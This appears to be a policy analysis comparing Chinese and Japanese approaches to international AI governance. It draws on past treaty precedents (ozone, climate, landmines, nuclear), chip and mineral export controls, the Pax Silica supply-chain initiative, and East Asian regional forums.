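When the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990, the 60 existing members accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). They still needed China and India to join because the two countries' CFC production could grow. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil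 would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four followed the original rules.

China's ministries disagreed about whether to join the treaty on CFCs. Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials about the debate for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. The chemical ministry feared that imported substitutes would ruin factories that had only just opened, and the State Planning Commission thought joining would slow growth. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because it supervised refrigerator makers, who could not export appliances containing CFCs to the treaty's members while China stayed outside. The ministries eventually agreed to hold out for money and technology, and China and India lobbied for an international fund.

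The London meeting increased both the penalty for staying out and the reward for joining. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports of these chemicals to non-members. The export ban would have affected China too, since it imported about 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991.

The reward for joining was the Multilateral Fund, which would pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The parties set it at $160 million for three years and allowed it to grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Countries outside the treaty could therefore see that joining would bring in more money.

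Developing countries also won a say in running the fund. They received seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and if consensus failed, a decision would need a two-thirds majority that included a majority of both developed and developing countries. A developing country that was unable to comply because the promised money or technology had not arrived could formally report this, and the parties would then suspend the violations procedure while they considered its case.

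Japan's main role was to provide money. Its share was 13.39%, or about $7.1 million a year, second only to the United States' share. It also took one of the seats reserved for industrialised countries.

The meeting adopted the package by consensus. China's delegate promised to recommend ratification, and China ratified in June 1991. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund a driving force behind ratification, and Pfluger considers such side payments the dominant factor for both China and India. The trade ban probably did more to persuade Chinese exporters, while the fund mattered most to companies that sold only in China.

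The money remained an incentive after ratification because China had to meet the treaty's procedural requirements to receive it. China missed its own voluntary reduction target for 1996, then changed its methods and met the binding 1999 freeze on CFCs. Chinese companies have received more than $1 billion from the fund, over a third of its total, according to Dialogue Earth. But the money was not always enough, and China delayed ratifying later amendments for years because its agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly feared losing a widely used pesticide. It eventually accepted further controls, including the Kigali Amendment on the gases that replaced CFCs, which it joined in 2021 (IGSD, 2024).

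Pfluger doubts that negotiators can repeat the deal where side payments are less clearly defined and sanctions are not a credible threat. Some governments at the time did not want to repeat it. One large contributor insisted in London that the fund set no precedent, and the parties wrote a similar reservation into the treaty.

### Climate: Japan rejects a second round

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for 37 industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels by 2012, according to GPS Daily's *Japan stands firm on Kyoto in Cancun*. It set none for China. The G77 and China had argued that rich countries caused most of the problem and should act first. Japan worked with the Umbrella Group, a loose coalition of mostly rich countries outside the EU that included the United States, Canada, Australia and Russia. The group wanted flexible rules and, increasingly,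 commitments from large developing countries.

The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. His decision gave Japan unusual leverage. The protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that joined accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and without the United States it could hardly reach that level unless Japan joined. Japan obtained credits for carbon absorbed by its forests, worth more than half of its 6% reduction target, and ratified in 2002. A minimum participation clause can therefore give bargaining power to a reluctant state whose membership the others need.

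By 2010 governments were discussing a second round of Kyoto targets. According to Third World Network, developing countries treated a second round as a test of rich countries' commitment and a condition for success at that year's conference in Cancun. Devex's *Japan opposes extension of Kyoto Protocol* reported that China led the pressure on Japan to continue. Jun Arima, a Japanese trade official, replied that Japan would not accept a new Kyoto target "on any conditions or under any circumstances". About 20 national leaders were reportedly preparing to telephone Prime Minister Naoto Kan to try to change his mind.

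Japan did not give way, and on the last day of the conference its ambassador told the UN climate secretariat that Japan had no intention of accepting obligations in the second period (Sakaba, 2010, *UNFCCC's COP16 Ambassador Mr. Mitsuo Sakaba's Note to the Executive Secretary*). His successor repeated the position a year later (Horie, 2011, *A Letter of COP 17 Ambassador Mr. Horie Masahiko*).

Japan argued that the Kyoto Protocol left out the largest emitters. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Japan's position regarding the Kyoto Protocol* (2010) that the United States and China produced 40% of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide but had no commitment to cut emissions under the protocol. The ministry wanted one binding framework that covered every major economy. Komai's *Cancun* (2010) reports Japan's calculation that countries with Kyoto targets produced only 27% of global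 emissions.

This was a strong argument on climate grounds, and it also suited Japanese industry, which would otherwise have faced binding limits that its Chinese and American competitors did not. Japan kept its voluntary target for 2020 but made it conditional on a fair agreement that included China and the United States. Europe and a few other countries went ahead with a second Kyoto period, which covered a much smaller share of world emissions than the first.

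The Cancun conference put voluntary pledges from rich and developing countries into the same UN decision. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed this in *Climate Change* (2010) as consistent with Japan's position. The Mexican chair adopted the text over Bolivia's objection, ruling that consensus did not give one country a veto. A year earlier in Copenhagen, a handful of objectors had blocked formal adoption of an accord that the United States, China and others had negotiated. An objector's power under a consensus rule may therefore depend on the chair and on how many allies the objector has.

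The larger obstacle was the division between the United States and China. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' emissions goals in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, and China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Because each country chose its own kind of target, China could accept a limit without following a rich country's timetable.

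The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this approach to all countries. Every party must set a target and report on its progress, but the treaty does not oblige any country to meet its target. Japan got the universal framework it had demanded, but it was weaker than the binding one Japan had described, and Japan had not made it possible. The United States and China joined the agreement together in September 2016, and it took effect that November, four days before Japan ratified it. The United States has since left it twice.

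### Landmines: Japan joins without its ally

In 1996 governments meeting in Geneva tightened the rules on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks required consensus and produced restrictions rather than a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. The rules of the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text, so no single state could block it.

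A coalition of small and medium-sized states from several regions supported the treaty, backed by a worldwide campaign of private groups. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a long transition period. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. China also stayed out, arguing that a country with long land borders needed mines for self-defence, but it accepted the milder Geneva rules.

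Japan at first shared some American reservations about banning landmines, and its Defence Agency valued mines for protecting the coast. Keizo Obuchi, the foreign minister, argued that it made no sense for Japan to pay to clear mines in Cambodia while refusing to ban them. Japan signed the treaty in December 1997 and had destroyed its stockpile of about a million mines by 2003. Its alliance with the United States survived partly because the government held that American mines at US bases in Japan were outside its control.

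Japan can thus sign a security treaty that the United States rejects, at least when the weapon matters little to Japan's defence and the treaty does not restrict American forces. The mine ban treaty eventually gained more than 160 parties, and its supporters credit it with discouraging even non-members from using and trading in mines. But it did not bind the largest military powers. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, had given up mines without Russia doing so when they felt safe, but left the treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

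### The four cases compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone | Climate | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voting rule** | US-Soviet draft, endorsed by a majority vote in the General Assembly | Consensus in London, with voting as a fallback | Consensus, loosely applied in Cancun | Two-thirds majority available |
| **Side payments** | Civilian nuclear technology | Multilateral Fund and access to substitutes | Forest credits for Japan and climate finance for poorer countries | Help with clearing mines |
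| **Verification** | IAEA inspections | National reports and air sampling | National reports with expert review | National reports, with fact-finding missions possible |
| **Great-power agreement beforehand** | United States and Soviet Union | Main industrialised producers | None before Kyoto, United States and China before Paris | None |
| **China** | Joined in 1992 | Joined in 1991 | No binding cut under Kyoto, own target under Paris | Stayed out |
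| **Japan** | Ratified in 1976 | Joined early and paid into the fund | Refused a second Kyoto target, joined Paris | Joined |

Agreement among the leading powers appears to have mattered more than the voting rule. China eventually joined the nuclear and ozone treaties, which began with such an agreement, and accepted a climate target of its own after the deal with Washington. The landmine negotiators avoided the great powers' vetoes but lost their participation. Four cases cannot prove the point, because the treaties also differed in how much China had to give up. The nuclear treaty let China keep its bombs, whereas the landmine treaty would have required it to destroy one of the world's largest mine stockpiles.

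Japan's behaviour is easier to predict from these cases. It resisted inspections that would have been stricter than Europe's and emissions limits that did not apply to its main competitors. Masaaki Taira's argument that AI rules cannot work without China follows the same reasoning. Japan would probably accept strict AI rules more readily if American, European and Chinese developers faced similar ones.

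### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most serious difference is that an AI agreement would be harder to verify. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and seal equipment, and scientists can detect CFCs in the air from abroad. In 2019, air samples from South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace new emissions of a banned CFC to eastern China, and the emissions later fell. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider who sees the building and its power supply cannot tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work. Inspectors could learn more from inside, but they might expose trade and military secrets. Japan's nuclear industry feared the same kind of exposure, and AI developers would have far more to lose, because someone who copies a finished model has most of what the developer spent its money to create.

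The number of states able to act is also much smaller for AI than it was for ozone. The ozone treaty needed 60 parties to cover 90% of production, while the United States and China alone could cover a similar share of large-scale AI computing power. This makes an AI agreement simpler to negotiate but removes the main tools that worked on ozone. A group of wealthy countries could threaten to shut China out of the refrigerator trade, but neither the United States nor China has much to fear from exclusion over AI, and either could retaliate by withholding chips, models or markets.

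Side payments would also have to be much larger than the ozone fund, which was worth at most $240 million over its first three years. Chemical companies could earn money from the substitutes, but a developer that agreed not to train a more capable model would have no equivalent product to sell. Some safety measures, such as testing, cost much less than a cap on capabilities and would fit the ozone precedent better.

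The nuclear treaty is a misleading model for a different reason. It mainly restrained countries that did not have the weapon, and those that had it kept it, whereas a limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the leading countries. Both would have reason to prefer a treaty that stopped everyone else, but China once denounced the nuclear treaty as a superpower monopoly and would struggle to defend a similar one to its partners in the G77.

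Delay also did much less harm in the earlier cases. China joined the nuclear treaty 24 years after it opened for signature, and developing countries could take ten years longer than rich ones to give up CFCs. These delays made the treaties easier to accept and did not ruin them. But if an AI treaty gave one of the two leading countries ten more years of unrestricted development, the other would have little reason to sign.

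## How do alliances, chips and export controls shape the two positions?

Japan relies on the United States for military protection and for much of its advanced AI, while China has to develop AI with limited access to American chips. These pressures explain much about which groups the two governments join, but less about what each wants AI rules to contain.

### Japan's two fears

Snyder (1984) argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that allies fear both abandonment, in which a partner leaves the alliance or fails to help in a crisis, and entrapment, in which a partner draws them into a conflict over interests they do not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A government that backs its partner loyally is less likely to be abandoned, but its support also encourages the partner to take risks, and the government may have to share the consequences.

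Firmness toward the opponent reassures the partner but can provoke the opponent, while conciliation can calm the opponent but make the partner doubt the alliance. The more a state depends on its partner, the more it should worry that the partner will abandon it.

Japan has reason for both fears. It would struggle to defend itself against China without American help, and it has few good substitutes for American AI. When Anthropic suspended its most advanced models worldwide in June 2026, Japanese users lost access. But China is Japan's largest trading partner, so an American technology conflict with China could cost Japan a great deal.

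Snyder's account can fit almost any outcome if one cites fear of abandonment whenever Japan follows Washington and fear of entrapment whenever it doesn't. A fairer test is to predict where Japan will do each. If the account is right, Japan should follow the United States most closely on matters that Washington treats as national security, even when this does Japan some harm, and differ mainly where this would not endanger American protection.

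Japan's export controls of 2023 fit this prediction. The United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and three months later it persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment too. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023. They don't name China, but they require individual licences to export 23 types of equipment to most destinations. The rules were a risk for Japanese manufacturers, although their sales to China rose for a time because Chinese factories bought large amounts of older equipment that the rules did not cover.

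Japan also kept some distance from Washington. The United States required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, but Japan did not impose a similar rule on its own citizens. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its controls further, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. This risk is close to what Snyder meant by entrapment.

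Japan has been more independent on AI governance. Without putting American protection at risk, it signed the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign, and a year later it did not join the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel.

Fear of abandonment explains less well the binding duties that the Japanese government drafted in November 2026. The duties would cover American developers, and in 2025 President Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. Japan could answer that its rules treat Japanese and foreign providers alike. Still, a government driven mainly by fear of abandonment would probably have waited for the United States to move first.

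### Who can withhold what

An advanced AI chip depends on suppliers in several countries, and some of them would be very hard to replace.

| Step | Main suppliers | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software | United States | The United States, from China |
| Manufacturing equipment | Netherlands, United States, Japan | All three, from China |
| Chemicals and silicon wafers | Japan | Japan, from most chipmakers |
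| Gallium, tungsten and rare earths | China | China, from Japan, the United States and others |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | The United States, from China, through rules on Taiwanese factories |
| Use in data centres | United States, China | The United States, from Chinese companies that rent chips abroad |

American companies, led by Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. American companies also sell most of the software that engineers use to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. The US government restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restrictions in July as part of a trade truce. Chinese companies such as Huawei can design capable AI chips but have more trouble manufacturing them.

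The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* discusses this bottleneck. Japanese and American companies make much of the equipment for coating, etching, cleaning and inspecting the silicon. Tokyo Electron, for example, supplies nearly all the machines that apply the light-sensitive coating for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Export controls are much more effective when these countries impose them together, because Chinese factories could otherwise buy many machines from a competitor in another country.

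Japanese companies make most of that coating and about half of the world's silicon wafers. Tokyo used this leverage in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean companies then looked for other suppliers to reduce their dependence on Japan.

China's main leverage comes from raw materials. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, most of the tungsten and about 90% of the refined rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, electronics and industrial equipment. Other countries have deposits, but building mines and refineries takes years.

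Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. Because TSMC's factories use American technology, the United States can restrict what they make for Chinese customers. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, but at higher cost and in smaller numbers. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off American and Japanese buyers from TSMC's chips too.

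### Export controls in late 2026

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker ones for Chinese customers, and the United States restricted those a year later. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, most of which comes from South Korea.

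The Trump administration relaxed part of this policy in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. At a briefing on Pax Silica, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, defended selling some Nvidia chips to China, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the US export control bureau, later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

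A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip can still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls on this route with a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that the rule took effect on 19 November.

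Singapore had signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains the day before the rule came out. Joining a US-led group therefore does not guarantee easy access to American chips, a point Chinese diplomats can use.

China has often responded to chip controls with mineral controls. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, nine days after Japan's equipment rules took effect. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington announced new chip restrictions. It added seven rare earths to its licensing system in April 2025, in response to American tariffs.

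Beijing announced much broader rare-earth rules in October 2025, but after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, it suspended them for a year. In November 2026, the Trump administration was still calling China's easing of rare-earth restrictions insufficient, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

### The dispute over Taiwan

On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the legal condition under which Japan may use force to help another country. She was the first sitting prime minister to describe such a specific case, according to *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations one year after Takaichi’s Taiwan remarks* (Johnson and Yoshida, The Japan Times, 2026). China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, reacted angrily.

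Beijing warned its citizens not to visit Japan and reimposed a ban on Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It did not specify which goods, according to *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026). By March it had also banned dual-use exports to a list of Japanese companies, according to ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026). Beijing presents the measures as a response to Japanese "remilitarization".

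The mineral restrictions have done the most damage to the chip supply chain. Johnson and Yoshida cite Chinese customs data showing that exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98% in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tonnes to 18. Manufacturers use yttrium oxide to protect the inside of chipmaking equipment, among other things. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxide, used in high-performance magnets, almost stopped. China had also halted some tungsten supplies by June, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

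That month the price of tungsten hexafluoride (WF6), a gas used to make chips, soared after a supply shock in Japan (Liang, 2026, *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*). The Chinese restrictions may have contributed, but Liang also cites low stocks and rapidly growing demand from chipmakers.

China's pressure has not changed Takaichi's position. *Why Japan and China Are Locked in a Dispute* (Gómez, 2026) reports that she won a landslide election victory in February 2026 and that, as of 25 November, her government still refused to retract her remarks about Taiwan. It also reports that arrivals from mainland China fell by 47% in October. Takaichi and Xi shook hands at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November (pictured in Hindustan Times, *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*, 2026), but the dispute continued, and it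 has also disrupted regional meetings.

Japan has responded by recycling more minerals and joining a G7 pledge to reduce reliance on single suppliers of rare earths by 2030. It is also working with the United States on new sources, but *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) describes geopolitical disputes slowing their progress. China's pressure therefore seems to have given Japan more reason to depend on the United States.

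Japanese companies have become more reluctant to leave China. In an October survey by PwC Japan, cited by Johnson and Yoshida, 49% planned to maintain their operations there, up from 39% a year earlier. The share considering moving production or procurement elsewhere fell from 26% to 23%. These companies have an interest in keeping Japan from being drawn into American conflicts with China, and a Japanese government would have to consider them before accepting stricter American export controls.

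### Pax Silica

Japan and six other states signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain arrangement, on 12 December 2025. Japanese and American officials signed a separate statement on economic cooperation before the meeting, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025). Japan joined five weeks after Takaichi's remarks, but it had been cooperating with Washington on chips for years, so the dispute is unlikely to be the main reason it joined.

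The *Pax Silica Declaration* is an agreement about who supplies AI. In it, governments undertake to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies. They also promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not name China. It has little to do with AI safety, and contains no commitments on testing AI models or preventing loss of control.

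The group has grown quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. In June, 35 governments, including Japan's, also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported "pro-growth" regulation and said they would explore exporting AI systems together.

On 15 November ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. According to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, they were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories plan five working groups, but the text imposes no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S.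 and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Jiji Press described the declaration as a message to China before a US-China summit four days later.

Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have called the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. They also object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its non-binding form probably appeals to Japan, which has long preferred voluntary cooperation. Japan also has more to offer in Pax Silica than in talks about frontier models, because its partners need its equipment and chemicals.

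According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides in AI race* (2026), Reuters saw a draft letter in which the State Department warned the 35 signatories of the June statement to "choose deliberately". Countries that joined China's competing framework would probably lose their place in the American one. Such a rule would affect Japan little, since it has not joined WAICO. But it would make it harder for Japan to recruit developing countries to the Hiroshima process if they came to see that process as part of an American camp.

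### Why chip shortages favour open models

China's foreign ministry responded to the reported letter by opposing "camp-based confrontation" and defending every country's right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli called Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation. They also said algorithms rely on open-source collaboration.

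Limited access to chips gives China a practical reason to promote open models. A company that sells access to a closed model must run it for every customer, which takes a lot of chips. If the company releases the model openly, a bank in Brazil or a university in Kenya can run it on hardware that the Chinese developer may not be able to buy. The developer gains foreign users without running the model for all of them, and those users then have a reason to want Chinese technology to stay available.

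The chip shortage is real, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the shortage cannot fully explain open models. Liang said openness was partly about culture and attracting talent, and the American company Meta released open models when it had plenty of chips. Open models also have support outside China's camp, since Japan and the other signatories of the June statement endorsed both open and closed models.

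China has also limited its own access to American chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China. Beijing apparently wants to be able to buy the best foreign chips while building an industry that doesn't need them.

China's case against exclusive groups is weaker because China was itself restricting supplies to Japan. When Zhang and Zhong accused Washington of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain", Japanese manufacturers could hardly obtain Chinese yttrium. Chinese officials can reply that Japan is rearming, but Washington gives much the same reason for denying chips to China.

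Both governments could use these supplies as side payments in a safety agreement. Minerals would be the simpler offer, because they would help Japan and the United States without directly weakening a limit on AI. More chips would give China computing power that such a limit might be meant to restrain. Washington has also weakened the offer of chips by agreeing to sell H200s for a share of the revenue, apparently without asking for a safety commitment.

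### Three explanations compared

Alliances, technological position and political systems could each explain why China and Japan want different things.

| Main cause | What it predicts correctly | What it fails to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Japan's equipment controls, its part in Pax Silica and its absence from WAICO | Japan's support for the Paris declaration and its plan for binding duties |
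| Technological position | China's complaints about chip controls and Japan's wish for compatible rules | The separate camps of two countries that both want American chips |
| Political system | China's emphasis on state sovereignty and Japan's signature on a human rights convention | The mix of democracies and monarchies in Pax Silica, and democracies in WAICO |

Japan and South Korea are both democracies and American allies, so neither can show whether a country's political system or its alliances explain which supply-chain group it joins. Countries that combine these traits differently are more informative. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies that signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Brazil and Indonesia are democracies that helped found WAICO. India, a democracy without a defence treaty with Washington, belongs to BRICS and also signed the declaration. Political systems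 are therefore a poor guide to which group a country will join.

The American chip controls can explain why China objects so often to technological blockades, but not why it wants governments to have the final say over AI at home. Xi Jinping was already promoting "cyber sovereignty", the right of each state to govern its own internet, in 2015, seven years before the controls.

Japan's preference for common voluntary principles also predates the current disputes. It proposed international principles for AI developers at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016, when Takaichi was communications minister. Japan buys technology from several places and sells equipment to many others, so it has good reason to want compatible rules whether or not an ally encourages it.

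The alliance with the United States explains Japan's export controls and supply-chain diplomacy best. Japan accepted equipment controls under President Biden and joined Pax Silica under President Trump, though the two administrations differed greatly on AI. Japan has been more consistent on AI governance than the United States, whose support for UN work on AI ended with the Biden administration. Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention three weeks after Trump returned to office.

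## Do East Asian states coordinate their positions on AI?

East Asian governments do not negotiate over AI as a group, although they use much of the same language about it and several have joined both Chinese and Japanese initiatives. No forum that includes both China and Japan has produced a common position for its members to take to the United Nations or to talks with the United States.

### The three-way summit

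China, Japan and South Korea have held nine three-way summits since 2008 and set up a permanent secretariat in 2011. The *Joint Declaration of the Ninth ROK-Japan-China Trilateral Summit* (2024), from the meeting in Seoul on 27 May, has two paragraphs on AI out of 38. The leaders noted "the importance of mutual communication on AI" and a need to deal promptly with its effects on daily life. They promised to "strive to resume" two lapsed series of ministerial meetings, one on science and one on information technology. They also acknowledged South Korea's work in hosting the AI Seoul Summit, which had ended five days earlier.

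The three governments were more specific on other subjects than on AI, for which they set no target and created no working group. They set a target of 40 million exchanges of people among their countries by 2030, and issued separate joint statements on intellectual property and pandemics. They also saw a "need to continue communication in the field of export control", which relates to the dispute over chips and minerals but commits them only to further talks.

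China, Japan and South Korea have not held a summit since their ninth, in Seoul. The leaders there promised regular summits "without hiatus", much as their predecessors had at the first and sixth summits, and looked forward to a tenth in Japan. After Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks on Taiwan in November 2025, China postponed a meeting of the three countries' culture ministers. A year later China was still demanding that she withdraw the remarks, according to Jiji Press's *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China Summit* (2026). The summits were irregular even before this dispute, with more than four years between the eighth and the ninth.

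### ASEAN Plus Three

ASEAN Plus Three brings the same three countries together with the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It grew out of the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, and its members still cooperate most closely on finance. They have a $240 billion arrangement to lend one another currency in an emergency, with agreed contributions and voting weights. China and Japan settled their rivalry over it by taking shares of 32% each.

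ASEAN+3 has nothing comparable on AI. When its leaders met in Manila on 17 November 2026, they adopted one statement on maritime trade and logistics and another on energy and food security, as Yi (2026) reported in *Lee urges stronger ASEAN+3 role as regional shocks spread*. Takaichi named financial cooperation, disaster response and organised crime as common challenges.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang flew home from Manila the day before the ASEAN Plus 3 summit, and China's agriculture minister took his place. His departure led to speculation that he was avoiding Takaichi, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, China Leaders Do Not Meet at ASEAN Plus 3 Summit* (2026). If he was, the leaders would probably have struggled to negotiate anything difficult on AI, even with the subject on the agenda.

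### What 21 economies could agree on

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has produced more text on AI, but it is not an East Asian forum. Its 21 members include the United States, Russia and Chile, but not Cambodia, Laos or North Korea. It makes decisions by consensus, and its agreements are voluntary.

At their 2025 summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, all 21 APEC members endorsed a 2026–2030 initiative to help them adopt AI, according to *Lee urges APEC leaders to back renewed talks with North Korea* (Yi, 2026). China took over as host in 2026, and that July it held two AI meetings within days of each other that ended in quite different texts. The Shanghai conference produced a chair's statement (Jiemian), and a forum in Chengdu produced APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

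| Subject | Shanghai, 17–20 July | Chengdu, 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text it was | The chair's | APEC members' |
| Human control of AI | AI must always remain under it | Not mentioned |
| Role of the UN | Central | Not mentioned |
| Supply chains | Should be stable, with fair competition | Not mentioned |
| Open-source models | Countries should build shared ecosystems responsibly | Members should support projects with strong security |
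| Data | Should flow in a "secure and orderly" way | Members will help it cross borders |
| Business | "Market-driven" | "Market-oriented" |

The Chengdu text needed American and Japanese consent, and it lacks several of China's main themes. Washington may have struck them out, or China may never have proposed them to a group that deals with economics. The final text is a list of good practices to exchange.

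The wording also helped, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The English version of the Chengdu statement always translates it as "secure" or "security" and does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". A Chinese reader can therefore find support for AI safety in a passage that an American official would read as about security.

By November even the term AI had become rare. In the paragraph on AI in their declaration, the *Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), APEC leaders used it only in the name of the Gyeongju initiative. Elsewhere in the paragraph they wrote "digital and emerging technologies", a phrase also used in the title of a separate APEC statement (2026) on employment and prosperity. They repeated the Chengdu wording about "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches". They listed data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse as risks, but did not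 mention losing control of AI.

Two days earlier, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, had said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Judging by the Outlook, the consensus was mainly that AI is good for growth.

The leaders also recognised the importance of transparency about measures that might disrupt supply chains. Japan can read this as a criticism of Chinese mineral restrictions, and China as a criticism of American chip controls. Such wording is easy to agree on because neither government has to change what it does.

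### South Korea between the camps

South Korea is not in the G7, so it had no part in writing the Hiroshima code, but it joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, as Arab News reported. It also signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology and stayed out of China's WAICO. These choices put it closer to Japan than to China, which is unsurprising given that it relies on a defence treaty with the United States and hosts about 28,500 American troops.

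South Korea has still tried to keep China involved. Chinese officials attended the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models. The companies included Zhipu AI of China and Samsung and Naver of South Korea, but none from Japan.

South Korea adopted binding domestic rules before Japan. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label the output of generative AI and take extra precautions in "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of very large models must also assess and reduce risks and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ operations of training computation.

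South Korea's penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any. But South Korea already has a legal duty covering the largest models, while Japan's government only began drafting a similar one in November 2026. A treaty with similar duties would add little to what Korean developers must already do.

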